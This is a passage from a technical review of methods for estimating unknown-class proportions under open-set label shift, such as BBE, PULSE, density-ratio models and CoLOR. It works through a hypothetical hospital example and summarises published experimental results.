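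All the tests use photographs, though suitable test data exist outside photography. Garg and colleagues tested their own open-set method on images, text and medical data, and reported target accuracies 10 to 25% higher than those of open set domain adaptation methods. Those gains don't show that training a new model is better than correcting an old one, because they were measured against domain adaptation methods.

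The shifts are also artificial. Ye and colleagues removed images from each class without regard to their content, so the distribution of images within each class stayed the same. The tests therefore show how the method behaves when the label shift assumption is true for the known classes. In a real hospital, a season with more cases of B might also bring milder cases or younger patients, and the tests don't measure how much that would matter.

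A natural next step would be to test changes in appearance. *COOkeD* describes versions of ImageNet-200 that add altered or newly collected images of the known classes from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C. Combining these with the shifts used here would require no new data. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats changes in the inputs and new classes as one problem, and notes that few adaptation methods have addressed both.

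Every test used balanced or nearly balanced source data, although Ye and colleagues took their prior from MAPLS, which they had developed for imbalanced classes. All the classifiers were small networks of the same type. A larger network might produce better features for detection, but it might also be more confident and leave even fewer labels for the correction to change.

No independent replication of the results seems to have appeared, though Ye presents the method again in his thesis. Liu and colleagues took up the same estimation problem a few months after the preprint by Ye and colleagues, using a semiparametric model instead of a ready-made detector. The code for the experiments is public, so others could repeat them. The most useful additions would be a calibrated closed-set method run on the accepted images and a table of errors in the known share.

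## Estimating the known share without examples of unknown inputs

A hospital may have no believable reference cases and no doctors free to label a random sample. It can still estimate the known share using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Several methods do this by replacing the reference set with an assumption about the unknown inputs. Any such method needs an assumption of this kind, because without one the same data fit many different known shares.

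### Why the data allow more than one answer

Suppose a blood test has three possible results. Among patients with A, 60% get a low result, 30% a medium one and 10% a high one. For B, the figures are 10%, 60% and 30%. The hospital sees only the totals in the second column, and the table shows two ways to explain them:

| Result | All patients | First explanation: A, B, new | Second explanation: A, B, new |
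|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 48, 72, 0 | 24, 36, 60 |
| Medium | 496 | 24, 432, 40 | 12, 216, 268 |
| High | 384 | 8, 216, 160 | 4, 108, 272 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80, 720, 200 | 40, 360, 600 |

The second explanation reassigns half of the patients with A and half of those with B to the new disease. The remaining patients with A still split 60/30/10, and those with B still split 10/60/30, so it is consistent with the source data. The two explanations differ in what the new disease looks like, and the hospital has no data on that.

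Liu and colleagues give the general argument. Take any number $s$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the share of every known class by $s$. The target distribution stays the same if the unknown inputs absorb the rest:

$$p_t(x) = s\rho_t \sum_{j=1}^K \pi_j\, p_s(x \mid y=j) + (1-s\rho_t)\, p^*(x),$$

$$p^*(x) = \frac{(1-s)\rho_t \sum_j \pi_j\, p_s(x \mid y=j) + (1-\rho_t)\, p_t(x \mid \text{unknown})}{1-s\rho_t}.$$

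The table uses $s = 0.5$, but $s$ can be as small as one likes, so the target data put only an upper limit on the known share. Patients with A or B can account for at most 120 low results, 496 medium ones and 384 high ones. At most 861 known patients (68 with A and 793 with B) fit within these limits, so the known share could be anything up to 0.86.

### An upper limit from the detector

The same reasoning works with the detector's output in place of a blood test. The detector cannot accept a negative fraction of the unknown inputs, so $\rho' = \rho_t\mu_1 + (1-\rho_t)\mu_0$ is at least $\rho_t\mu_1$, and therefore

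$$\rho_t \leq \frac{\rho'}{\mu_1}.$$

For the hospital, this gives an upper limit of $0.74/0.90 = 0.82$ on the known share, so at least 18% of its patients have an unknown disease. The true figure is 20%. With 1,000 patients in each sample, allowing for sampling error raises the limit to about 0.85 at 95% confidence, so the hospital can report that at least 15% of its patients have an unknown disease.

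The limit exceeds the true share by $(1-\rho_t)\,\mu_0/\mu_1$. It is close to the true share here because the detector accepts few of the new patients. If the detector accepted 40% of them, the limit would be 0.89, which is still correct but less informative.

The limit can fail if the detector accepts some known classes more often than others. With acceptance rates of 95% for A and 85% for B, the detector accepts 70.8% of the hospital's patients. Dividing by the average rate gives $0.708/0.90 = 0.79$, which is below the true share of 0.80. Dividing by the lowest class's acceptance rate always gives a valid upper limit, here 0.83. The hospital can get a slightly tighter limit by turning the joint equations for labels and acceptance into inequalities. For each output, patients with A and B cannot produce more cases than the hospital observes. The largest known share that satisfies all the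 inequalities is 0.82.

### Best Bin Estimation

A stricter threshold usually gives a closer limit. Write $\mu_1(\eta)$, $\mu_0(\eta)$ and $\rho'(\eta)$ for the fractions of known, unknown and target inputs that score at least $\eta$. Then

$$\frac{\rho'(\eta)}{\mu_1(\eta)} = \rho_t + (1-\rho_t)\,\frac{\mu_0(\eta)}{\mu_1(\eta)}.$$

The second term is never negative, so the lowest ratio over all thresholds is the best of these upper limits. It equals the known share exactly when there is a threshold that some known inputs pass and no unknown ones do. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in an estimator called Best Bin Estimation (BBE), developed for positive and unlabelled data, the case of one known class. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses BBE to estimate the prevalence that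 its training method needs.

Taking the lowest ratio in a sample would go wrong, because very few inputs pass a very strict threshold and the ratio becomes erratic. BBE therefore adds a margin for sampling error and picks the threshold that minimises the sum

$$\frac{\hat\rho'(\eta)}{\hat\mu_1(\eta)} + \frac{1+\gamma}{\hat\mu_1(\eta)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_t}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_s}}\right),$$

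where $\gamma$ is a small constant and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. It then reports the ratio at that threshold, without the margin.

Suppose the raw scores of the hospital's known and new patients follow bell curves of equal width, so that one threshold accepts 90% of the first and 10% of the second. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, five thresholds give:

| Known patients above | New patients above | Ratio | Ratio plus margin, 1,000 per sample | Ratio plus margin, 100,000 per sample |
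|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 31% | 0.862 | 0.95 | 0.871 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.822 | 0.92 | 0.832 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.806 | 0.93 | 0.818 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.801 | 1.02 | 0.823 |
| 5% | about 0% | 0.800 | 2.54 | 0.974 |

With 1,000 patients per sample, BBE would select the second of these thresholds and give an estimate of 0.82. With 100,000, it would select the third and give 0.81. The ratio at the strictest threshold is correct on average, but with the smaller samples its standard error is about 0.17, which is too large for the ratio to be useful.

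Let $\rho^*$ be the lowest true ratio and $\eta^*$ the threshold that attains it. Garg and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for large enough samples,

$$|\hat\rho_t - \rho^*| \leq \frac{\text{constant}}{\mu_1(\eta^*)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n_t}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n_s}}\right).$$

The estimate therefore converges to the best upper limit, which may be higher than the known share. The remaining error, $(1-\rho_t)\,\mu_0(\eta^*)/\mu_1(\eta^*)$, is never negative, so with enough data BBE can underestimate the share of unknown inputs but not overestimate it. With bell curves, no threshold excludes all the new patients, and the estimate approaches 0.80 slowly.

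#### Running it on an existing detector

The guarantee holds for any fixed score, so the hospital can run BBE on its detector. BBE needs raw scores, because a detector that outputs only 0 and 1 has only one useful threshold. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since only their order matters.

The risk is that some unknown inputs get the highest scores. If the detector uses the largest logit, a patient whose new infection looks like a textbook case of B will score as high as a real case of B. Suppose that at every threshold, the detector accepts patients with the new infection at least a quarter as often as the others. The ratio then never falls below $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$, so the hospital estimates the unknown share as at most 15%, when it is actually 20%.

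A change in class frequencies causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose 10% of patients with A and 2% of those with B pass a strict threshold, and no new patients do. In the source, where A and B are equally common, 6% pass. In the hospital, A has become rare, so only 2.2% pass and the ratio is 0.37. With 100,000 patients per sample, BBE would select this threshold over all those in the table and estimate the known share as 0.37.

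Weighting each source patient by $\pi_j/c_j$ removes the error, but the hospital must know $\pi$ quite accurately. If it believes $\pi_A$ is 0.12 instead of 0.10, the ratio is 0.76. A user with an uncertain estimate of $\pi$ should avoid thresholds at which acceptance rates differ this much between classes.

The published tests do not establish how well BBE would work with a ready-made detector. Garg and colleagues mainly used classifiers trained to tell known examples from the unlabelled data, so those classifiers had already seen the unknown inputs, without labels. They also chose when to stop training using labels that a real user would not have. When half of the unlabelled data were positive, the average error was 0.011 on film reviews and 0.023 on handwritten ones and sevens, but 0.176 on photos of dogs and cats with a ResNet classifier.

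The full method alternates between BBE and further training, and it reduced these errors to 0.008, 0.003 and 0.078 without that help. In one test with a simpler network on a two-class version of CIFAR10, however, the error rose from 0.177 to 0.225. Further training usually reduces the error, but someone using the detector as a black box cannot train it further.

### When the proportions have a unique solution

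BBE needs a region of inputs or scores where the unknown class never occurs. With several known classes, one such region may not be enough. In the paper where they named open set label shift, Garg and colleagues give three conditions on these regions. They state the conditions for a finite number of possible inputs and assume that the user knows the source and target distributions exactly.

**Weak positivity** requires a set of inputs that the unknown class never produces and on which no known class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. This condition is necessary whenever every class, including the unknown one, occurs in the target. The blood test violates it because only a low result excludes the new disease, and a single result cannot separate A from B. The counts therefore also fit 68 patients with A, 793 with B and 139 with a new disease that always gives a high result.

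Weak positivity is not sufficient, because two different sets of inputs may each seem to exclude the unknown class. Garg and colleagues construct an example with five possible inputs, shown here as counts per 1,000:

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Target total | Unknown, if the classes have 300 and 300 | Unknown, if they have 190 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 356 | 68 | 0 |
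| 2 | 30% | 30% | 207 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 90 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 42 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 305 | 305 | 305 |

In the first solution, inputs 3 and 4 never come from the unknown class, and the known share is 0.60. In the second, inputs 1 and 2 never do, and the known share is 0.69. Both solutions satisfy weak positivity. (The paper prints 0.0645 for the unknown class's probability of input 3 in the second solution, but the total of 90 requires 0.0065.)

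**Strong positivity** requires every known class to have some inputs that no other class produces. This is sufficient for estimating the known share. Suppose half of patients with A carry an antibody that nobody else carries, and half of those with B carry another. If 40 of the hospital's patients have the first antibody and 360 have the second, then 80 have A and 720 have B, whatever the new disease looks like otherwise. If only A had its own antibody, the condition would fail.

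**Separability** requires that the known classes share no inputs with the unknown class and, again, that no known class is a weighted combination of the others. This condition is also sufficient. If the new disease always causes a rash, and A and B never do, the hospital can set aside everyone with a rash and apply an ordinary label shift method to the rest. A and B may overlap with each other, but even a few patients with the new disease and no rash would violate the condition.

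The two sufficient conditions aren't necessary, since another of the paper's examples meets neither and still has a unique solution. But none of the conditions can be confirmed from the target data. Moving some known patients into the unknown class always gives another explanation that fits the data, and the conditions exclude it only by assuming that the unknown class doesn't have the distribution this would give it.

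A black-box user sees only the models' outputs, so the conditions have to hold for those outputs. The hospital's thresholded detector and its classifier each have two possible outputs, which makes four combinations, and new patients produce all four. The antibodies wouldn't help, because these outputs don't show who carries them.

### PULSE

Garg and colleagues designed a method for data that satisfy strong positivity and named it PULSE (positive and unlabelled learning post label shift estimation). After splitting the data into a training part and a held-out part, it has five steps:

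1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data. A user who already has one can skip this step.
2. For each known class, run BBE on the classifier's probability for that class. This compares how often source inputs from the class and target inputs of all kinds exceed a threshold. Divide the resulting shares by their sum to estimate $\pi$.
3. Resample the source data so that its class proportions match this estimate.
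4. Train a new model, the discriminator, to separate the resampled source data from the target data, and use it to estimate the unknown share.
5. Reweight the classifier's probabilities by $\hat\pi_j/c_j$ and multiply them by the discriminator's probability that the input is known. The remainder is the probability of "unknown".

Step 4 rules out strictly black-box use. The target data contain many known inputs, and a large network can memorise them as "target", which makes it worse at telling known inputs from unknown ones. Between rounds of training, PULSE therefore estimates the known share with BBE and discards that fraction of the target inputs, choosing those that look most like source data. The remaining inputs should be mostly unknown.

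The hospital could replace step 4 with a single run of BBE on its existing detector, using the resampled source data. Step 5 already has the same form as the combined classifier of Ye and colleagues. This would need no reference set or training, but it would depend on no unknown inputs getting the detector's highest scores.

Step 2 estimates $\pi$ but doesn't use the sum of the shares to estimate the share of unknown inputs, because BBE overestimates each known share and these errors add up. Suppose 40% of patients with A get a probability of at least 0.95 for A, and so do 1% of those with B and 2% of the new patients. Then 4.3% of the hospital's patients pass the threshold, and the estimated share of A is 0.108 instead of 0.08. If 40% of patients with B, 1% of those with A and 1% of the new patients pass the threshold for B, its estimated share is 0.727 instead of 0.72. The two estimates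 leave 16.5% for the new disease instead of 20%. Dividing them by their sum doesn't fully correct the errors, and $\pi_A$ comes out as 0.13 instead of 0.10. The relative error is largest for the rare class, because even a small fraction of the other patients is large compared with it.

Garg and colleagues show that if the top scores are pure for every class, the total error of the estimated shares is bounded by a quantity of order $\sqrt{K^3\log(K/\delta)/n} + \sqrt{K^2\log(K/\delta)/m}$, where $n$ is the number of source inputs and $m$ the number of target inputs. If the top scores are impure, the bound has a further term that does not vanish however large the samples are. They acknowledge that dividing by the sum is a heuristic and that PULSE can fail when BBE does.

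#### Results on seven datasets

The experiments cover photos (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Entity30), newsgroup posts, cell data (Tabula Muris), images of breast tumour tissue (BreakHis) and photos of skin diseases (DermNet). Garg and colleagues chose some classes at random, merged them into one unknown class and removed them from the source. They also randomly varied the class proportions between source and target. The unknown share ranged from 22% on CIFAR10 to 64% on Tabula Muris.

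The comparison methods come from open set domain adaptation, and the table shows the most accurate of them in the main results for each dataset. The results are averages over three runs, and accuracy counts "unknown" as a class:

| Dataset | Classifier alone | Domain adaptation | PULSE | PULSE's error in the unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 67.1% | 70.4% | 86.1% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR100 | 46.6% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 0.078 |
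| Entity30 | 32.0% | 42.2% | 58.0% | 0.054 |
| Newsgroups | 39.3% | 43.4% | 62.2% | 0.061 |
| Tabula Muris | 33.8% | 76.5% | 87.8% | 0.058 |
| BreakHis | 70.0% | 71.5% | 79.1% | 0.054 |
| DermNet | 41.4% | 43.8% | 48.9% | 0.043 |

The gains over domain adaptation are between 5 and 19 percentage points. Five of the seven gains fall within the claimed range of 10 to 25%, and the two on medical images are smaller. The domain adaptation methods ran with their default settings. Garg and colleagues report that changing these settings improved the methods, so careful tuning would have narrowed the gap.

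Errors add up when a separate positive-and-unlabelled problem is solved for each class, without steps 3 and 4. On CIFAR100, this approach recognised 99% of unknown images but labelled only 23% of known ones correctly, and its estimate of the unknown share was off by 0.30. However, PULSE was not the most accurate method in every comparison. Its error in the unknown share on CIFAR100 was 0.078, compared with 0.046 for a plain discriminator between source and target data.

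### A density-ratio model that allows overlap

Liu and colleagues object that separability conditions are hard to enforce in practice and exclude many common distributions. Two bell curves overlap everywhere, for example, so neither has a region of its own. Their method allows the unknown class to overlap with the known ones but restricts the shape of its distribution.

They number the known classes from 0 to $K-1$, with $K$ for the unknown class, and assume that every density $f_k$ has the form

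$$f_k(x) = f_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha_k + \beta_k^\top \phi(x)\big).$$

The features $\phi(x)$ are a fixed list of numbers that the user computes from the input, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are unknown parameters. The log ratio of two classes' densities is therefore a linear function of the features. The model is *semiparametric* because it fixes the form of the ratios but does not restrict $f_0$.

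This form rules out the second explanation in the blood-test example. If the scores of one known class follow a bell curve around 0 and those of an unknown class follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the log ratio is the straight line $2x - 2$. Moving half of the known inputs into the unknown class turns the line into a curve that is flat for low scores and steep for high ones, which doesn't fit the model. Liu and colleagues prove that the proportions are unique if the classes have different values of $\beta_k$, the features are not redundant and some unknown inputs exist. Because of the last condition, the theory doesn't cover a hospital with no new disease.

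They fit the model with an EM algorithm. It estimates the probability of each class for every target input, then fits a logistic regression with $K+1$ classes to the source labels and these probabilities, and repeats both steps. The algorithm may stop at a local maximum, so they recommend trying several starting points. A 95% confidence interval for a class's share contains every value at which the share can be fixed without lowering twice the maximised log-likelihood by more than 3.84. They believe these are the first valid confidence intervals for the problem.

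#### Comparisons with PULSE

Liu and colleagues simulated three known classes and one unknown class, all following six-dimensional normal distributions that fit their model exactly. The source and the target had 1,200 examples each, and 40% of the target was unknown. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical error in the estimated unknown share was 4 percentage points with their method and 10 with PULSE. Their intervals contained the true value in 93 to 95% of cases. Their method's accuracy was 71.5%, about 7% higher than PULSE's.

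They also used real data on mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the unknown class:

| Price range | True share | Density-ratio estimate and 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% (18.5 to 23.0) | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% (16.6 to 21.0) | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% (17.0 to 21.4) | 36.8% |
| Highest (unknown) | 40% | 41.4% (38.7 to 44.2) | 38.8% |

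PULSE estimated the unknown share slightly better here, but it failed on the known classes, giving the range next to the unknown one nearly twice its true share. Over 100 random splits of the data, PULSE averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for the density-ratio model.

These tests show that PULSE can be badly biased when its condition fails. They are weaker evidence about inputs such as photographs, because the datasets had only 6 and 20 features. Liu and colleagues leave high-dimensional features and violations of their model to future work. For example, if the "new disease" is two different infections, the log ratio may not be linear, even if it is linear for each infection separately. The estimate could then be biased even if its confidence interval is narrow.

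Fitting this model means training a new classifier, but its features could be the outputs of the existing models. The hospital could use the detector's log-odds, $\log\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$, and the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities. If the combined outputs are calibrated except for a wrong slope and constant in the detector's log-odds, every log ratio is linear in these features. The fit would then recalibrate the detector for the real unknown inputs without a reference set. This approach needs a detector with graded outputs and seems to be untested.

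### Estimators that tolerate contamination

Another group of methods treats the unknown inputs as contamination and asks how far they can distort the other estimates. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, turn each input into a vector of features $\Phi(x)$ and average it over each source class and over the target. They then look for the mixture of class averages that comes closest to the target average:

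$$\min_{\theta}\; \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{K} \theta_j\, \overline{\Phi}_j - \overline{\Phi}_t \Big\|^2, \qquad \theta_j \geq 0.$$

If the features record the classifier's decision and the $\theta_j$ sum to one, this is BBSE with the proportions constrained to be nonnegative. In the version for contaminated data, the $\theta_j$ may sum to less than one, and one minus their sum is the estimated unknown share.

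In the hospital example, suppose the method uses two features. The first is 1 when the detector accepts a patient whom the classifier labels A, and the second is 1 when it accepts a patient labelled B. Both are 0 for a rejected patient. If the detector accepts 90% of patients with each disease, the method estimates a known share of 0.82, which is again $\rho'/\mu_1$. Leaving part of the target unexplained amounts to assuming that the unknown inputs average zero on every feature, which here means that the detector rejects them all.

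More generally, unknown inputs don't harm a least-squares fit if their average features are at right angles to those of the known classes. Dussap and colleagues' method can also define the features with a *kernel*, a measure of similarity between inputs. If the kernel falls to zero with distance, inputs far from all the source data nearly meet the right-angle requirement, but a new disease that resembles B does not. *Label Shift Quantification*, Dussap's slides on the method, concludes that the method is robust to certain types of contamination, depending on the features.

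A guarantee for every type of contamination exists for maximum likelihood, but it covers less. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies the proportions among the known classes and does not estimate the unknown share. If the classifier gives true source probabilities, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$,

$$C\,\|\hat\pi - \pi\|_1^2 \leq (1-\rho_t) + \frac{K\log(N/K) + \xi}{N},$$

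where $N$ is the number of target inputs and $C$ is a constant that depends on how distinct the classes are. The result applies to ordinary closed-set EM, whatever the unknown inputs look like.

The bound applies to the squared error, so the error may grow with the square root of the unknown share. Lecestre considers the effect minor when that share is small compared with $K\log(N/K)/N$, which is about 1% for the hospital's two diseases and 1,000 patients. At an unknown share of 20%, the guarantee is too loose to help, and closed-set EM estimated $\pi_A$ as 0.26 instead of 0.10. But if the new disease is rare, the hospital could estimate $\pi$ with ordinary EM and use it to weight the source data for BBE.

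### What takes the place of the reference set

The methods differ in how much they assume about the unknown inputs and in what they return:

| Method | Assumption about the unknown inputs | Result | Existing models unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit $\rho'/\mu_1$ | None | Highest possible known share | Yes |
| BBE on the detector's score | None of them get the highest scores | Known share, possibly too high | Yes |
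| PULSE | Each known class has inputs that they never produce | All shares and a new classifier | Trains a new discriminator |
| Density-ratio model | Log density ratios are linear in the chosen features | All shares with intervals, and a new classifier | Fits a new classifier |
| Feature matching, shares summing to less than one | Their average features are zero or at right angles to the known classes | All shares | Yes |
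| Closed-set maximum likelihood | They are rare | Proportions of the known classes only | Yes |

Three of the methods that leave the models unchanged can estimate or bound the known share, and all three err towards missing unknown inputs if the data on the known classes are right. A hospital may accept that if it wants an alarm with few false positives, but it will prefer a reference set, a random sample of labels or a new model if it wants to know the full extent of an outbreak.

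The upper limits are also useful to a hospital with a reference set. Suppose the detector accepts 40% of new patients but only 10% of the reference cases, so the linear correction gives a known share of 0.875. At a stricter threshold, the detector might accept 50% of known patients and 6% of new ones, or 41.2% of all patients. The upper limit would then be $0.412/0.50 = 0.82$, which is below the estimate. With 10,000 patients in each sample, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the hospital has the class proportions right, its reference cases must be too easy to reject.

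## When the known classes change in appearance

The estimators above measure quantities such as $\mu_1$ or the confusion matrix on source data and then use them on the target. This works only if inputs within each known class keep the same distribution. A new scanner at the hospital breaks that condition by producing darker images of the same diseases, and both the classifier and the detector may respond to the difference. The scanner can easily change while a new disease is spreading, and *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* gives medical imaging as an example of new devices and new diseases arriving together.

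### Familiar patients counted as unknown

Suppose the detector accepts only 70% of patients with known diseases on the new scanner, instead of 90%, and still accepts 10% of those with the new disease. It then accepts $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of all patients. The hospital still uses the old rate, $\mu_1 = 0.9$, so the linear correction gives a known share of $(0.58 - 0.10)/0.80 = 0.60$. The hospital therefore reports that 40% of its patients have the new disease, although only 20% do.

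As with unequal acceptance rates, the estimate is the true known share multiplied by $(m_1 - \mu_0)/(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $m_1$ is the real acceptance rate on known inputs. This factor is 0.75 here. Unequal rates did harm only when the class proportions changed, but a new scanner causes the error even if they stay the same:

| True unknown share | Patients accepted | Estimated unknown share |
|---|---|---|
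| 0% | 70% | 25% |
| 5% | 67% | 29% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 63% |
| 80% | 22% | 85% |

In the top row, the hospital wrongly reports an outbreak of an unknown disease. The upper limit on the known share, $\rho'/\mu_1$, is also wrong. It is $0.58/0.90 = 0.64$, so the hospital would claim that at least 36% of its patients have an unknown disease. If the new images were clearer and the detector accepted 95% of known patients, the hospital would instead underestimate the unknown share, at 15%.

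The error also affects the probabilities for individual patients. The detector now rejects 420 patients in 1,000, of whom 240 have a known disease and 180 have the new one, so the chance that a rejected patient has the new disease has fallen from 69% to 43%. The hospital's estimates imply 86%, because the hospital attributes the extra rejections to the new disease.

A change in the scanner can also distort the estimated class proportions. Suppose there is no new disease, but the change lowers the classifier's accuracy on each known disease from 75% to 65%. The classifier then labels 38% of patients as A, and BBSE estimates $\pi_A$ as 0.26 instead of 0.10. These are the same numbers that a new disease produced in the earlier example, where the scanner was unchanged.

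### Why the outputs do not reveal the cause

The detector's decisions fit two different accounts of the same 1,000 patients:

| | New scanner, 20% unknown | No change in images, 40% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted | 560 | 540 |
| Known, rejected | 240 | 60 |
| Unknown, accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Unknown, rejected | 180 | 360 |
| Total accepted | 580 | 580 |

A perfect reference set does not help, because both accounts have the same $\mu_0$ of 10%. The accounts differ on the known patients, and the hospital has no labelled images of these patients from the new scanner.

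Raw scores give a little more information, because the hospital can check whether any mixture of its source scores and reference scores reproduces the target scores. If darker images get middling scores that are rare in both samples, no mixture will fit. But a new disease unlike the reference cases could also produce middling scores, so a bad fit doesn't identify the cause. A good fit doesn't rule out a scanner effect either. If the detector gives some dark images of A and B the same scores as the reference cases, a mixture that overstates the share of unknown patients will fit perfectly.

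### Conditions that restore a guarantee

Chaudhari and colleagues use the term *background shift* for any change in the distribution of the known classes, including changes in their frequency and in their appearance. Under background shift, strong positivity, the condition behind PULSE, is no longer enough. In the antibody example, half of patients with A carried an antibody that nobody else had, so 40 carriers meant 80 patients with A. If only a quarter of the 80 carry it in the target, there are 20 carriers, and the same calculation gives 40 patients instead of 80. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there are distributions that satisfy strong positivity and allow error-free classification, but on which the algorithm is wrong at least half the time on average.

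Chaudhari and colleagues replace strong positivity with two conditions:

- **Separability:** some model of the kind being trained can separate the new class from the known ones without error.
- **Support overlap:** any known input that can occur in the target could also have occurred in the source, even if it was rare there.

Support overlap matters most for the scanner. If 5% of the source images came from the new type of scanner and all the target images do, the overlap condition can hold. It probably fails if no source images came from that type, and an unfamiliar image of A then falls outside the source data, just as an image of the new disease does.

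#### How CoLOR works

CoLOR (constrained learning for open-set recognition) searches for a rule that flags as many target inputs as possible while flagging less than 1% of source inputs. Under the two conditions, a region with no source inputs contains no known target inputs either, so any target input there must be new. A *domain discriminator*, by contrast, is trained only to tell source from target, so it can reduce its error by flagging every image from a scanner that was rare in the source but is common in the target.

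The 1% allowance is a weak point. If the new scanner produced 0.5% of source images and 60% of target images, a rule could flag every image from that scanner and stay within the limit. Wald and Saria's earlier error bound for this type of method therefore depends on how common such rare source inputs can become in the target.

CoLOR retrains the model. It splits the source and target data into training and validation parts, then trains a network with one output layer for the known classes and several for detecting new inputs. Each detection layer is trained to flag a different share of the target inputs. Of the layers that flag less than 1% of the source validation inputs, CoLOR keeps the one that flags the most target validation inputs. With a pretrained network, CoLOR can train just the last few layers, but this still requires access to the internal features, so a hospital with a black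 box cannot use it.

#### What the theorem covers

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, separability and support overlap are enough to identify the new inputs. Chaudhari and colleagues' main theorem covers finite samples, but only for one known class, normally distributed data and a linear model with more features than examples. The known class moves from one side of the origin to the other between source and target, and the new class lies in a different direction. Under the theorem's conditions, with high probability, the domain discriminator has an AUROC below 0.5 and the constrained rule has an AUROC above 0.9.

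One of these conditions requires the new class's share of the target to be less than $(n+m)/(1024\,m)$, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and target inputs. With samples of equal size, this limit is just under 0.2%. The hospital's 20% share would meet the condition only if there were over 200 times as many source patients as target patients. The theorem therefore explains why a discriminator can fail when new inputs are rare, but it doesn't bound the error in the hospital's case. It also concerns how well the rule ranks inputs, not how accurately it estimates the new class's share.

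#### Results with and without background shift

The experiments use photos of scenes (SUN397), small photos of objects (CIFAR100) and product reviews. On SUN397, the known classes are types of indoor scene and the new class is an outdoor scene that makes up about 7% of the target. To create the shift, Chaudhari and colleagues changed the mix of subtypes within each known class. For the reviews, they changed the mix of positive and negative opinions.

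The table shows how well four methods detected the new class on SUN397, using a ResNet-50 network. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes what fraction of the flagged inputs belong to the new class as a method flags more of them. Random flagging would score about 0.07. ARPL, which scores inputs by their largest logit, uses no target data before deployment, so it is the closest of the four to a ready-made detector.

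| Method | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, shift | AUPRC, no shift | AUPRC, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The discriminator's AUPRC drops from 1.00 to 0.54, as the theory predicts. It detects the new class perfectly when only that class distinguishes target from source, but it starts flagging known scenes when their mix changes.

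CoLOR's advantage is much smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR100, its AUROC is 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ARPL, and PULSE does slightly better than CoLOR on a measure that combines detection with classification. On the reviews, CoLOR's AUROC is 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the next best method. These tests are also designed to satisfy the support overlap condition, so they provide little evidence about performance on an entirely new scanner.

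A better network may help as much as a better method. With ResNet-50, a classifier trained only on source data correctly labels 72% of the shifted known scenes, and CoLOR raises this to 83%. With features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, the source-only classifier reaches 97% and CoLOR 98%. A hospital choosing between products could therefore ask how each performs on images from several scanners.

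### Updating the model during deployment

*Test-time adaptation* updates a model on unlabelled target inputs as they arrive. A simple version recomputes the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its activations. If a new scanner makes every image darker, this can cancel much of the change. Tent, a widely used method, also adjusts a few parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. Both versions need access to the network's internals.

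#### When class frequencies change too

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *ODS*, studied changes in appearance and class frequency together, with no unknown inputs. They assume that some set of features exists in which each class keeps its distribution, for example features that ignore brightness. Their bound on the difference between source and target error is

$$C\,\Big\|1 - \frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}\Big\|_1 \cdot \text{BSE} \; + \; 2(K-1)\,\Delta_{CE}.$$

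$C$ is a constant, and the division is class by class. BSE is the highest error rate on any source class, and $\Delta_{CE}$ is the largest change in how often the model mistakes one class for another. Better estimates of $\pi$ reduce only the first term. If the scanner raises the rate at which the hospital's classifier mistakes A for B from 25% to 35%, the second term is 0.2 even if the hospital knows $\pi$ exactly.

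ODS therefore combines an existing adaptation method with an estimate of the current class frequencies. To get this estimate, it adjusts the original model's probabilities so that inputs with similar features get similar labels, and averages the labels of recent inputs. It then combines the adjusted probabilities with the adapted model's predictions.

Zhou and colleagues found that adaptation alone can lower accuracy. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR10 photos and made some classes ten times as common as the others. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised accuracy from 14.7% to 50.6% on photos with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 92.4% to 69.6% on photos with altered brightness, which the original model handled well. Tent averaged 56.2% over all the corruptions, barely above the 55.8% without adaptation. ODS was more accurate than the other methods in the comparison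 on almost every corruption.

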